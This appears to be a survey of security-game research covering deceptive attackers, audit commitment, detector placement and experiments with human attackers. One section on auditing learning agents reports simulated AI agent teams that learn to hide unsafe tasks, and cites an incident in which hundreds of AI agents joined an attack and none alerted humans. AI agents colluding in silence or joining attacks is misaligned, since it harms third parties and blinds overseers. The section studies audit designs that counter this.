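An attacker who knows that the defender is learning from his attacks may choose them to mislead her. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, use the same game with two deployments. Suppose the attacker behaves as if deployment 1 were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that he finds the deployments equally attractive and covers each half the time. He then attacks deployment 1 and expects 1.5 instead of 0.75, while her loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5. She can't detect the deception because he always acts as an attacker with those false payoffs would.

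The defender has ended up with the maximin policy, which she could have calculated from her own losses before the first attack. Gan and colleagues prove that leading her to a maximin policy is always one of the attacker's best deceptions. Whatever she believes about him, she can limit her loss to the maximin level, so she never chooses a policy if she expects it to draw an attack on a deployment with less coverage than that level requires. A maximin policy can give every deployment just this minimum, so the attacker can strike his favourite deployment at the lowest coverage she would accept there.

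The damage depends on the game. With targets A, B and C, the same deception leads the defender to cover A with probability 0.455 and B with probability 0.545. The attacker strikes C and expects a payoff of 2 instead of 1.76, while the defender's loss rises only from 2.82 to 3.

Gan and colleagues' remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a response to each type she might identify. Suppose she announces that if the two deployments seem equally attractive to the attacker, she will cover them with 0.5 and 0.49. An attacker who keeps up the pretence must now strike deployment 2, where he really gains only 0.51, whereas behaving honestly would get him 0.75.

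The defender can't cut the coverage of deployment 2 regardless of what she learns, because an honest attacker would then strike there and she would lose 0.76. A rule that applied to only one pretence would also fail, since the attacker could act as if deployment 1 were worth 1.01 instead of 1. Gan and colleagues therefore start from a finite list of possible types. They rate a rule by the share the defender keeps of the payoff she would get if the attacker were honest, using the type for which this share is lowest. Their algorithm finds the rule with the highest rating, and under this rule no type gains by pretending.

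For an unlimited or unknown set of types, they suggest a simpler rule. The defender computes the usual policy, then adjusts coverage slightly to steer the attacker at random among the tied deployments, more often towards those she prefers. In the game with two deployments, this would lower the attacker's payoff for pretending from 1.5 to 1, but he would still pretend because his payoff for honesty is 0.75.

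In Gan and colleagues' simulations, a defender who ignored manipulation usually lost very little by it. She lost much more when the attacker could pretend to be a pure opponent, one whose gains are exactly her losses. They consider such attackers natural in security problems, so a defender can't easily dismiss the pretence as implausible. The model leaves out losses during the learning period. The attacker also needs to know the defender's losses to choose the best pretence. The remedy requires her to use 0.49 when she would rather use 0.5, so it works only if he believes she will keep to her rule.

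### Why a successful defender is tempted to stop monitoring

If monitoring deters every attack, inspections find nothing, and the defender could save money by skipping the next one. An attacker who foresees this has no reason to be deterred.

A single deployment with the payoffs of B illustrates the resulting loss. The attacker gains 6 from an unaudited violation and loses 2 if an audit catches him, so an audit rate of 0.75 deters him. Each audit lowers the defender's payoff by 3 but prevents the loss of 12 that an unaudited violation would cause.

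| | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Violation rate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Defender's total cost | 2.25 | 3 |

Without commitment, the defender audits only if she expects enough violations to make an audit worthwhile. An audit saves 12 if there is a violation, so the probability of a violation must be at least 3/12 for her to audit. The audit rate is the same in both columns, but without commitment a quarter of the attacker's opportunities end in a violation.

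Heavier penalties help only a defender who can commit. If the attacker lost 18 when caught, an audit rate of 0.25 would deter him, and the total cost with commitment would fall to 0.75. Without commitment, the audit rate would also fall to 0.25, but the violation rate would stay at 0.25 and the total cost at 3, because the violation rate depends only on the defender's costs.

Economists have analysed both cases in richer settings. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a tax agency that decides whether to audit a return after receiving it. *Auditing without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a contract with a firm that knows its own costs and may misreport them. In both models some cheating continues in equilibrium, because audits wouldn't be worth their cost if everyone were honest.

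### Making the promise believable

Xu and colleagues argue that the defender will keep to her signalling scheme because the attacker would otherwise stop trusting the signals. This reputation argument depends on how soon anyone would notice a breach.

Suppose the defender in the audit example stops auditing. She saves 2.25 per month until the attackers notice, and from then on she pays 3 per month instead of 2.25, because nobody believes her any more. If they notice after one month, keeping the promise is worthwhile as long as she values each month at 75% or more of the one before. If they take a year to notice, she has to value each month at almost 98% of the one before, which a manager who expects to change jobs soon may not do.

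Small cuts in monitoring are especially hard to notice. An outsider would need about 75 observations to tell an audit rate of 0.65 from the promised 0.75 with reasonable confidence. Secrecy makes cuts even harder to detect. An agency that hides its monitors also hides whether it has any, so it can lose the benefit of commitment even if it keeps its promise.

Delegation works by removing the temptation to skip audits. A legislature can give an audit office money that the office may spend only on audits. Skipping an audit then saves the office nothing, so it has no reason to skip one even when it expects to find no violations. A long contract with an outside firm has a similar effect if cancelling it costs more than the defender would save. Neither arrangement stops the office or firm from doing careless audits, or from moving them to places where violations seem more likely. The legislature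 can also cut the office's next budget after a year with few violations.

The defender can also let outsiders check the random draw:

1. She publishes the monitoring probabilities and a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret number. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the number but prevents her from changing it later.
2. Each day, she combines the secret number with a public random value that nobody controls, such as the result of a lottery. A published formula turns the combination into that day's assignment.
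3. After a month, she reveals the secret number. Anyone can now recompute the assignments and compare them with the records of where monitors went.

The secret number prevents an attacker from working out today's assignment in advance, and the public value prevents the defender from choosing a secret number that produces a convenient schedule. She needs a new secret number every month because the old one is now public.

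The method proves which assignments the draw produced, but not that the monitors turned up or did their work. To verify that, outsiders need evidence the defender can't easily invent, such as time-stamped reports signed by the people she inspected. The method also exposes breaches sooner. In the audit example, an attacker who can check the records every month finds out in one month instead of a year that the audits have stopped, so a much less patient defender can make a believable promise.

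## Simulations

Researchers simulate security games by generating payoffs, computing the defender's policy and having a simulated attacker respond. These simulations can show how fast a method runs, or how much a policy gains over a simpler rule within the model. Because researchers choose the payoffs and program the attacker's behavior, the results don't show whether real attackers have those payoffs or respond that way.

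### How quickly a computer can find the policy

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues compared their programs with DOBSS, the fastest general method at the time, on random games with five monitors. For each deployment they drew four whole-number payoffs. The defender's payoff from a monitored attack and the attacker's payoff from an unmonitored one were between 0 and 100, and the other two were between −100 and 0.

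With 20 deployments, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds, about 140,000 times faster. ERASER-C, the version for monitors that make tours, took the same time as ERASER.

For five monitors and 20 deployments, DOBSS works with 15,504 complete assignments, while ERASER works with only 20 coverages, one for each deployment. DOBSS ran out of memory on larger games, so the researchers tested only their own programs on those.

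A defender who uses ERASER still has to turn the coverages into a lottery over assignments. The researchers used a linear program with one variable per assignment, which would again be slow in a large game. If monitors can go anywhere, the earlier method of laying the coverages along a line avoids this problem.

The faster programs, ERASER and ORIGAMI, also solve fewer kinds of game. They are limited to security games with one type of attacker, whereas DOBSS can solve any Stackelberg game, including those with several types.

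Random payoffs are adequate for measuring speed but poor for estimating what an agency would gain from a policy. When payoffs are random, a deployment that is valuable to the attacker is no more likely than any other to be valuable to the defender. Real attackers and defenders probably agree more often about which deployments matter. That would make the game closer to zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game the defender gains nothing by publishing its monitoring probabilities.

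### What remains slow

Problem size is no longer much of an obstacle if each monitor can go to any single deployment. The method for uncertain payoffs described in the previous section solved games with 10,000 deployments. Games with tours or many types of attacker are still difficult. *Pure or Unstable* adds methods that protect the defender against unfavourable ties.

Another difficult case is an attacker who moves through a network one step at a time. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, describe placing detectors against such an attacker as strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when the numbers in the problem are small.

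The largest network tested has 33 nodes, five of which are the attacker's targets. When the attacker can't see the detectors, the method checks every possible placement. Five detectors can be placed on the other 28 nodes in 98,280 ways, few enough for a computer to check. With 280 nodes, there would be about 14 billion ways.

### How often the published policy fails as a Nash policy

The best published policy is always a Nash policy if monitors can skip any stop and the attacker strikes once. Korzhyk and colleagues simulated games to find out how often the best published policy is not a Nash policy when those conditions don't hold.

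With restricted schedules and one attack, the paper reports that it failed in a "vanishingly small" share of games. One likely reason is that failure requires an unusual combination of payoffs, as in the earlier example with two tours.

An agency has only its own game to solve, so the result for that game matters more to it than the average over random games. It can check directly whether its published policy is a Nash policy by looking for a mix of attacks that are all best responses to the policy, and against which the policy is a best response for the defender.

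When the attacker could strike several deployments at once, the published policy was not a Nash policy in a relatively large number of games. Korzhyk and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out. First, the best published policy must be the same as it would be against a single attack. Second, none of the attacker's Nash probabilities for a single attack may exceed 1 when multiplied by the number of attacks.

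Deployments A, B and C don't meet this condition. With one attack, the attacker's Nash probabilities are 0.194, 0.161 and 0.645. Doubling the last gives 1.29, which can't be a probability. Even so, the two kinds of policy agree here:

| | One attack | Two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best published coverage | 0.412, 0.529, 0.059 | 0.429, 0.571, 0 |
| Nash coverage | 0.412, 0.529, 0.059 | 0.429, 0.571, 0 |
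| Loss if published | 2.82 | 8.14 |
| Loss at the Nash equilibrium | 3.87 | 8.45 |

With two attacks, the attacker always strikes C and chooses between A and B for the other. The defender no longer monitors C, because a monitor does more good at A or B.

The policies can also be far apart, as in this example from Korzhyk and colleagues with one monitor and two attacks:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
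| Defender's loss (monitored / unmonitored) | 0 / 2 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 1 |
| Attacker's payoff (monitored / unmonitored) | 5 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Best published coverage | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nash coverage | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker strikes deployment 1 whatever the defender does. The published policy puts half its coverage on deployment 2 so that he makes his other attack on deployment 3, and the loss is 2. If he can't see the policy, coverage can't influence where he attacks, so the monitor stays at deployment 1 and the loss is 10.

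A defender who used the published policy against an attacker who wasn't watching would lose 10.5, only 0.5 more than with the Nash policy. If the attacker was watching, a defender who used the Nash policy would lose 8 more than necessary. A defender in this game would therefore need to be very confident that the attacker isn't watching before choosing the Nash policy.

### An intruder who sees all, some or none of the detectors

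Kouam and Rass study an intruder who is already inside a computer network and is trying to reach a critical system. They represent the network as an *attack graph*, in which each node is a weakness the intruder can exploit and each link is a step he can take. The defender puts detectors on some nodes, and a detector always catches an intruder who passes through its node.

The intruder moves while the defender is away, and the defender returns at random times. In the tests, the intruder takes an average of two steps between visits. The probability that he completes *n* steps before the defender returns is then (2/3)ⁿ, or 44% for a route of two steps and 13% for a route of five. The intruder tries to maximize his chance of reaching the critical system, and the defender tries to minimize it.

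The study compares three cases:

- **Hidden.** The attacker regards every placement of the detectors as equally likely. The defender works out which route he will take and places the detectors accordingly.
- **Partly learned.** The attacker has beliefs about where the detectors are, which may be wrong. The defender doesn't know these beliefs but knows how likely each set of beliefs is, perhaps because she planted misleading clues.
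- **Fully seen.** The attacker knows exactly which nodes have detectors and plans his route around them.

The last case corresponds to publishing the schedule, not the probabilities. Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, because they think random ones are often hard for network administrators to carry out.

#### A small example

In the example, the attacker has two short routes, one through node B and one through node C, and a long route through D and E. Without detectors, he succeeds with probability 0.80 on either short route and 0.35 on the long one. The defender has one detector.

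If the attacker sees the detector, he takes a short route without one and succeeds with probability 0.80. For an attacker who has partly learned the defence, the paper gives 0.60. This is the average over the detector's four possible positions for an attacker who goes through B. He fails if the detector is there and otherwise succeeds with probability 0.80. The defender could do better by choosing the position well. If the attacker were equally likely to go through B or C, a detector at either node would cut his chance of success to 0.40.

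The defender can get the same result without hiding the policy if she announces that the detector will be at B or C with equal probability and keeps the draw secret. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.40 on either short route, half his chance when he sees the detector itself. The study doesn't include this option, so it can't show what a defender loses by publishing a random policy.

#### Tests on three systems

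Kouam and Rass also tested their method on attack graphs for two robots and a web application. On the graph for the MiR100, a mobile robot that moves goods around warehouses, the attacker's chance of success was the same in all three cases. Many of his entry points lead to a given target by only one route, so knowing where the detectors are doesn't help him avoid them.

The graph for Unguard, a demonstration web application with deliberate security flaws, has four largely separate lines of attack. On this graph, the three cases led to different placements and success rates. With the best placements, the attacker's chance of success fell from about 0.375 with one detector to 0.09 with five.

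Kouam and Rass compared these placements with a simple rule that guards the shortest route to the target:

| Attacker's chance of success with five detectors | Best placement | Shortest-route rule |
|---|---|---|
| MiR100 | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 0.09 | 0.275 |

The rule works badly on Unguard because an attacker who finds the shortest route blocked can take a parallel one. The best placement instead puts a detector on a database that lies on two of the four attack routes.

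A defender who plans for a partly informed attacker provably does no worse, on average, than one who faces a fully informed attacker, because wrong beliefs can't lead the attacker to a better route than full knowledge would. This guarantee holds only if the defender knows how likely each set of beliefs is. It would fail, for example, if she overestimated how many attackers her clues had misled.

The attack graphs for the robots come from security researchers' assessments of real machines. An automated tool produced the one for Unguard, and the tool's graphs vary depending on which of its software agents does the search. The attacker's and defender's speeds are assumptions in every case, as are the perfect detectors. The results are therefore better evidence about which placements work best on these graphs than about how often a real intruder would succeed.

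### Audits of agents that learn

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) simulates a team of software agents that has to find its best response to a policy by trial and error, rather than calculate it as the attacker has done so far.

The team earns a shared reward for completed tasks, whether or not they are safe. Several agents witness each task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting it. Since the whole team loses its reward when an agent reports, the agents learn to stay silent. An auditor then starts auditing agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks. The researchers cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In the transcripts they reviewed, investigators found no agent that had tried to alert humans.

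#### Why enough fines may not be enough

Suppose two agents witness an unsafe task worth 10 to the team, and the auditor can impose expected fines of 12 in total. A silent agent owes its fine even if the other agent reports. The team's expected payoffs are:

| Expected fines | Both silent | Only agent 1 reports | Only agent 2 reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | −2 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
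| 11 and 1 | −2 | −1 | −11 | 0 |

Under both sets of fines, the team does best if both agents report. But with equal fines, a silent team does worse as soon as one agent starts to report, so a team that learns in small steps stays silent. With unequal fines, the team gains when agent 1 starts reporting and gains again when agent 2 follows.

Casheekar and Tangirala turn this reasoning into a test that they call the *strict elimination certificate*. They divide the agents into groups, each of which learns a single probability of silence for all its members. The auditor then checks a plan for the audits as follows:

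1. For each group, add up the expected fines and any other costs of staying silent.
2. Add up the value of the unsafe tasks that the group's members witness. Count a task once for every member that witnesses it.
3. If the first total is larger, the group will learn to report whatever the others do. Remove the group and all the tasks its members can stop.
4. Repeat the check with the remaining groups and tasks. The plan meets the certificate if every group can be removed in this way.

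With fines of 11 and 1, agent 1 passes because 11 is more than 10. Its reports stop the task, so agent 2 then needs only a fine above zero. With fines of 6 and 6, neither agent passes.

Casheekar and Tangirala prove that if a plan meets the certificate, the team learns to report from any starting point, provided that each learning step follows the exact slope of the expected reward. If the plan does not meet the certificate, a team that starts close enough to complete silence never learns to report everything, apart from borderline cases where the two totals are equal.

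If the two agents belong to the same group, the task counts twice, and the fines have to exceed 20. Let *p* be their shared probability of silence. If they make separate random choices, the team's expected payoff is 10*p*² − 12*p*. Lowering *p* from 1 to 0.99 changes this from −2 to −2.08, so the team has no reason to start reporting. If one random draw decides for both agents, the expected payoff is (10 − 12)*p*, which rises with any reduction in *p*.

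The timing of the fine also matters. If agents owed it only when the unsafe task went ahead, the separate choices would give 10*p*² − 12*p*² = −2*p*², and the team would learn to report.

#### Five ways to spend the same budget

The main test of the certificate used 24 randomly generated networks of 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses for each task. Agents that witnessed the same task were always in different groups. Each run started with a team that had already learned to stay silent. The researchers compared five ways of dividing the audits, all with the same cost and the same total of expected fines:

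- **Reference.** Start with the cheapest plan a search can find that meets the certificate, then add audits until no set of agents could profit by staying silent together.
- **Uniform.** Audit every agent with the same probability.
- **Coalition.** For every set of agents that might stay silent while the rest report, divide their expected fines by the value of the tasks they would complete. Make the smallest of these ratios as large as possible.
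- **Tie-aware coalition.** Several plans may do equally well under the coalition rule. Choose the one that meets the certificate by the widest margin.
- **Even coalition.** Among the same tied plans, choose the one that spreads audits most evenly.

In the two-agent example, the coalition rule ranks fines of 6 and 6 equally with fines of 11 and 1, because the ratio is 12/10 for both. The tie-aware rule would select 11 and 1, and the even rule would select 6 and 6.

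The last column below counts the runs in which the team completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of safe ones:

| Plan | Networks on which it met the certificate | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 24 | 57.4% | 22 |
| Tie-aware coalition | 24 | 58.0% | 26 |
| Coalition | 0 | 99.6% | 0 |
| Even coalition | 0 | 99.98% | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 99.98% | 0 |

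The share of unsafe tasks completed was 42 percentage points lower under the reference plan than under the coalition plan (95% interval 38 to 46 points). Uniform audits had almost no effect.

Casheekar and Tangirala caution that choosing a plan by the certificate changes several features of the plan at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the certificate as the cause. One possible alternative is that concentrating audits on a few agents might help for other reasons. In an earlier set of runs, the reference plan left between 40 and 51 of the 64 agents unaudited.

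Meeting the certificate was also not nearly enough in practice. More than half the unsafe tasks still went ahead under the two best plans, and every successful run was on a network with four witnesses per task. The proof assumes exact learning steps, but these agents learned from samples. In the earlier runs, a silent team typically had an 82% chance of finishing a batch of 512 rounds with no reports of unsafe tasks, which left it with no example of what a report would earn. Training four times as long on some of those networks lowered unsafe completions from 42% to 27%.

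Quadrupling the audit budget shrank the difference between the reference and coalition plans to about one point, too small to tell which was better.

#### Which agents learn together

The earlier runs also tested the effect of how agents were grouped. When agents that witnessed the same task were in different groups, the team completed 51% of unsafe tasks. With the same audits but randomly shuffled groups, it completed 85%. The researchers had designed those audits for the first arrangement, but giving the shuffled groups their own audits at the same budget only narrowed the difference from 34 points to 26. When they also doubled both budgets, the difference fell to about five points, with an interval that included zero. With doubled budgets and the original audits, the difference was 19 points.

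When all agents shared one network but made separate random choices, none of 48 runs succeeded. With the same audit budget, all 48 succeeded when a single random draw decided for the whole team. The single draw also changed how the agents explored, so the improvement may not come only from the change in expected reward. However, a team that reports or stays silent as one can't stop an unsafe task while letting a safe one continue.

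At up to four times the original budget, 174 of the 390 runs that met the certificate succeeded across the plans and groupings tested, compared with none of the 330 that didn't. At eight times the budget, 7 of 16 runs succeeded without meeting it. An auditor who relied on the certificate at that budget might therefore run more audits than the team needed.

In these simulations, the researchers told the auditor which tasks were unsafe and, in most runs, which agents witnessed them. When they gave it the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, unsafe completions under the reference plan rose from 51% to 66%. The agents were small neural networks that repeatedly met the same eight situations, so the tests don't show whether an agent would recognise an unfamiliar unsafe task.

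## Laboratory experiments with people as attackers

The basic model assumes that the attacker calculates every expected payoff and picks the highest. Researchers have tested this assumption by having volunteers play the attacker and paying them according to the points they win. In most of these experiments, the policy designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than policies that allowed for the attacker's mistakes.

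### Pirates, doors and COBRA

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Participants tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, which were guarded by three pirates. The screen showed what the participant and the pirates would each gain or lose at every door. Depending on the game, participants saw where the pirates had stood in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or learned the exact probability that each door was guarded.

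The study involved 218 people and 2,960 games. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students played 14 games each. They started with 8 dollars, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and took home 13.09 dollars on average. Forty people played each combination of payoffs, policy and information.

One of the four sets of payoffs was zero-sum. The researchers chose the other three so that a small departure from the attacker's predicted choice would hurt the defender. The experiment is therefore a good test of how a defender's policy can fail, but it probably exaggerates how often such failures occur.

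Their own method, COBRA ("Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption"), changes the usual calculation in two ways. The first change allows for *anchoring*. People who know nothing about a set of options tend to treat them as equally likely, and they move away from this belief slowly as they learn more. COBRA assumes that the attacker sees

perceived coverage = α × average coverage + (1 − α) × true coverage

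where α is 1 for someone with no information and 0 for someone who sees the policy perfectly. The second change allows for imprecise choices. The attacker may pick any door that looks within ε points of the best one, and the defender plans for whichever of these doors would hurt her most. Pita and colleagues set ε at 2.5, which left three or four doors in play.

Anchoring alone can undermine the best published policy for A, B and C. When α is 0.5, the attacker perceives coverages of 0.373, 0.431 and 0.196, so he expects 2.55 from attacking A or B and only 1.22 from attacking C. He attacks A or B, and the defender loses more than 5.6 instead of 2.82.

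The students behaved in a similar way. These are the results for the first set of payoffs when participants knew the exact coverages:

| Policy | Defender's payoff if its assumptions hold | Participants whose choice was at least that good for her | Her actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against a rational attacker | 0.39 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| COBRA with α = 0.37 | −0.30 | 95% | −0.33 |
| Maximin | −1.63 | 100% | between −1.63 and −1 |

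The first policy depends on the attacker choosing one particular door, and only one participant in eight did so. The maximin policy is safe against every choice but spreads the pirates too thinly. COBRA reduces coverage at doors that few people choose.

With the third set of payoffs, the policy for a rational attacker did significantly better than all the others, including COBRA, when participants knew the coverages. Pita and colleagues then tried COBRA with another value of α on 40 new participants and got an average of −1.35, compared with −1.5 for the rational-attacker policy. In the zero-sum game, allowing for anchoring helped when participants had seen five rounds but hurt when they had seen 20 or knew the coverages.

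In the three games that weren't zero-sum, intermediate values of α worked better than 0, even though participants who know the exact coverages should have no use for anchoring. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to evaluate a policy that spreads coverage over many doors and then choose unpredictably. Because they tested several values of α on the same four games, the best result for each game overstates what a defender would get if she chose α in advance.

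When participants saw no rounds, COBRA put the pirates at the few doors that would look best to someone who thought all doors were equally guarded. Many participants chose those doors. With the second set of payoffs, raising α from 0 to 1 improved the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.70. This policy leaves other doors almost unguarded, so it would be a serious mistake against an attacker who had been watching.

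### Quantal response

COBRA draws a sharp line between doors that the attacker might choose and doors that he never will. *Quantal response* replaces the line with a gradual decline: the attacker chooses better options more often, but not always. If *V*ᵢ is his expected payoff at deployment *i*, he attacks it with probability

e^(λ*V*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(λ*V*ⱼ) over all deployments)

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to a best response. At λ = 0.76, he is about twice as likely to attack one deployment as another that is worth one point less to him.

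For A, B and C, this attacker responds to two policies as follows:

| | A | B | C | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best published policy** | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.059 | |
| Attacker expects | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 | |
| Chance of attack | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.78 |
| **Best policy against quantal response** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | |
| Attacker expects | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 | |
| Chance of attack | 21.2% | 33.5% | 45.3% | 4.33 |

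Under the best published policy, all three deployments give the attacker the same payoff, so he chooses each a third of the time regardless of λ. The second policy gives him a reason to prefer C. This is the policy that did better against an attacker who had watched for a limited number of days.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, extended a test of this idea that they had first published in 2011. They used a similar game with eight gates and three guards, but always showed the coverages. They recruited at least 80 people for each game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received 50 cents plus a bonus of one cent per point, which averaged 1.45 dollars for 40 games.

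The main experiment compared ten policies on seven sets of payoffs. Three came from quantal response, with λ estimated either from the earlier student data (0.76) or from a new group of Mechanical Turk workers (0.55), or with an adjustment described below. Four came from *prospect theory*, in which people overrate small probabilities and feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. This is how the quantal response policy with λ at 0.55 compared with its rivals:

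| Rival policy | Sets of payoffs, out of seven, on which quantal response did significantly better |
|---|---|
| Best against a rational attacker | 6 |
| Maximin | 7 |
| COBRA | 5 |
| Prospect theory (two versions) | 7 and 6 |
| Prospect theory with a margin for error (two versions) | 4 and 7 |

None of the rivals did significantly better than quantal response at the 10% level. COBRA did worse at doors outside its margin. At one such door, the attacker could gain 1 or lose 10, so COBRA gave it a coverage of at most 0.05. About one participant in ten chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 whenever no guard was there.

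Many participants seem to have preferred the least guarded gate simply because it was the least guarded. Yang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for that gate to the quantal response formula and tested the resulting policy on four new sets of payoffs with 80 people. In two of the sets, the defender had a lot to lose at the gate that the ordinary quantal response policies guarded least, and more than 10% of participants chose it. The adjusted policy guarded that gate more heavily, nobody chose it, and the defender did significantly better. In the other two sets, the defender had little to lose at the least guarded gate, and the policies performed about equally.

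Quantal response predicts any one person's choice poorly. The choice it rated most likely was wrong for about two-thirds of participants, as often as the prediction of perfect rationality. It was much better at predicting how a group's choices would be spread over the gates. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, its predictions were off by about 0.22 and those of perfect rationality by 0.76. A defender can use these group predictions to see which deployments attract enough people to need coverage. Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theory for Security*, note that the US Coast Guard's patrol scheduler for Boston harbour relies on a quantal response model.

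### Weighing coverage, reward and penalty separately

In the quantal response formula, people make errors around a correctly calculated expected payoff. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, dropped this assumption. They replaced the expected payoff with a simple sum:

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The reward is what the attacker gets from an unmonitored attack, and the penalty is a negative number. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the three weights from the choices 33 people made in ten games.

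At every deployment, an extra 0.1 of coverage has the same effect on this sum as a 2.7-point cut in the reward. Under expected payoffs, the effect would depend on the stakes, and 0.1 of coverage would matter five times as much at A as at C. People who use the simple sum are in effect looking for a deployment with low coverage and paying rather little attention to the penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues checked both formulas against choices in 100 other games. The spread of choices was statistically consistent with the new formula in 51% of those games and with ordinary quantal response in only 8%. Adding the defender's own payoffs to the sum didn't help.

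The two formulas can give very different forecasts. Under the best published policy for A, B and C, ordinary quantal response predicts that a third of attackers strike C. The formula with the weights above predicts 82%, because C has almost no coverage. The defender's expected loss is then 3.37 instead of 4.78.

The main competing method in these tests was MATCH, which does not predict the attacker's behaviour. It limits how much the defender can lose from any mistake by the attacker. If the attacker gives up half a point by choosing the wrong deployment, the defender may lose at most half a point more than if he had chosen correctly. The defender can make this limit stricter or looser. In earlier experiments MATCH had beaten quantal response on more than 100 sets of payoffs, which raised doubts about whether modelling attackers was worthwhile.

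With the new formula, the result was reversed. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. The Mechanical Turk workers received one dollar plus a bonus for performance, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the obvious answer in two trivial games. The table counts the sets of payoffs, out of 22, on which each policy gave the defender a significantly higher average:

| Participants and game | New formula better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
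|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

For the last row, Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, so a modest amount of relevant data was enough to improve the policy. They also improved MATCH by using the new formula to measure the attacker's mistakes and set the limit on the defender's loss. The gap then almost closed, with five wins for the new formula, three for MATCH and no clear difference on the other 14.

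These counts probably overstate the differences an agency would see. The researchers picked payoffs for which the competing methods recommended clearly different policies, because otherwise they could hardly have told the methods apart in an experiment of this size.

### People who learn from success and failure

Participants in the experiments so far played separate games, and the Mechanical Turk workers in Yang and colleagues' study didn't find out how they had done until the end. But poachers go back to the same forest and remember where rangers caught them. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Game of Thrones* that earlier models, which use past attacks to estimate how attackers weigh risk and reward, ignore how an attacker changes his behaviour after a success or a failure. In the formulas above, a poacher is equally likely to return to a site whether he has just escaped from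 it or been arrested there.

A companion paper, *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, also questions the assumption that enough data from the first few rounds will produce a reliable model. The choice of early policies may matter as much as the number of attacks. If rangers patrol a park's richest site heavily in every early round, even thousands of attacks elsewhere reveal little about what poachers would do if those patrols became rare.

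The SHARP model adjusts a site's attractiveness for past success and failure and accounts for people misjudging probabilities. Its developers compared it with earlier models in experiments that each lasted several weeks, with a separate group of Mechanical Turk workers for each model, and SHARP performed better. They later ran tests with wildlife protection experts at a national park in Indonesia. Weeks of repeated play are closer to poaching than a single half-hour session, although participants who get caught still lose only points.

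*Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* compares models of how people learn in a game where they repeatedly attack computers, some of which may be *honeypots*, decoys meant to catch intruders. Two models came closest to what participants did. In one, a person judges each option by remembered outcomes of similar choices. In the other, a modified form of Thompson sampling, a person picks each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best one.

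Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016) cite earlier evidence that attackers fall into distinct groups according to how they behave. A single λ estimated from all attackers can hide these groups. If half the attackers always made the best choice and the other half chose at random, that λ would describe neither half.

### What imperfect attackers mean for warnings

The warning schemes described earlier are especially sensitive to how people choose. In the air marshal example, the captain bluffs so often that a warned attacker has an expected payoff of exactly zero whether he attacks or leaves. The scheme assumes that he leaves, but quantal response predicts that he attacks half the time, however large λ is, because the payoffs are equal.

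If λ is so large that the attacker almost never misses a real difference in payoff, the defender's expected loss with warnings is 0.425. This is more than twice the 0.2 predicted by the theory but still less than the 0.65 without warnings. If the captain bluffed on 75% of unprotected flights instead of 82%, a warned attacker would expect to lose about 0.04 by attacking. If he therefore chose not to attack, the defender's expected loss would fall to 0.275.

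An attacker with a small λ may not act on a warning. He also makes more mistakes when there is no warning, and sometimes stays away when attacking would benefit him. Warnings could then help little, or even make things slightly worse. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in people who received warnings. Real people might react to a bluff in ways the formula leaves out, such as ignoring all warnings after finding one false.

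### Do paid volunteers behave like real attackers?

The obvious objection to these experiments is that people earning a cent per point have little in common with terrorists. Yang and colleagues' participants took an average of 28 minutes to play 40 games, or about 42 seconds per game. Carefully calculating eight expected payoffs would have taken them longer and earned them a few cents. A group planning a real attack can spend months on the same decision, discuss it and check the arithmetic.

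The objection is stronger for some kinds of attack than for others. An and Tambe expect poachers to make more mistakes than terrorists, because poachers can't plan each attack in detail, and they expect opportunistic thieves to make even more. By that reasoning, experiments with volunteers are more informative about poaching and petty crime than about terrorism.

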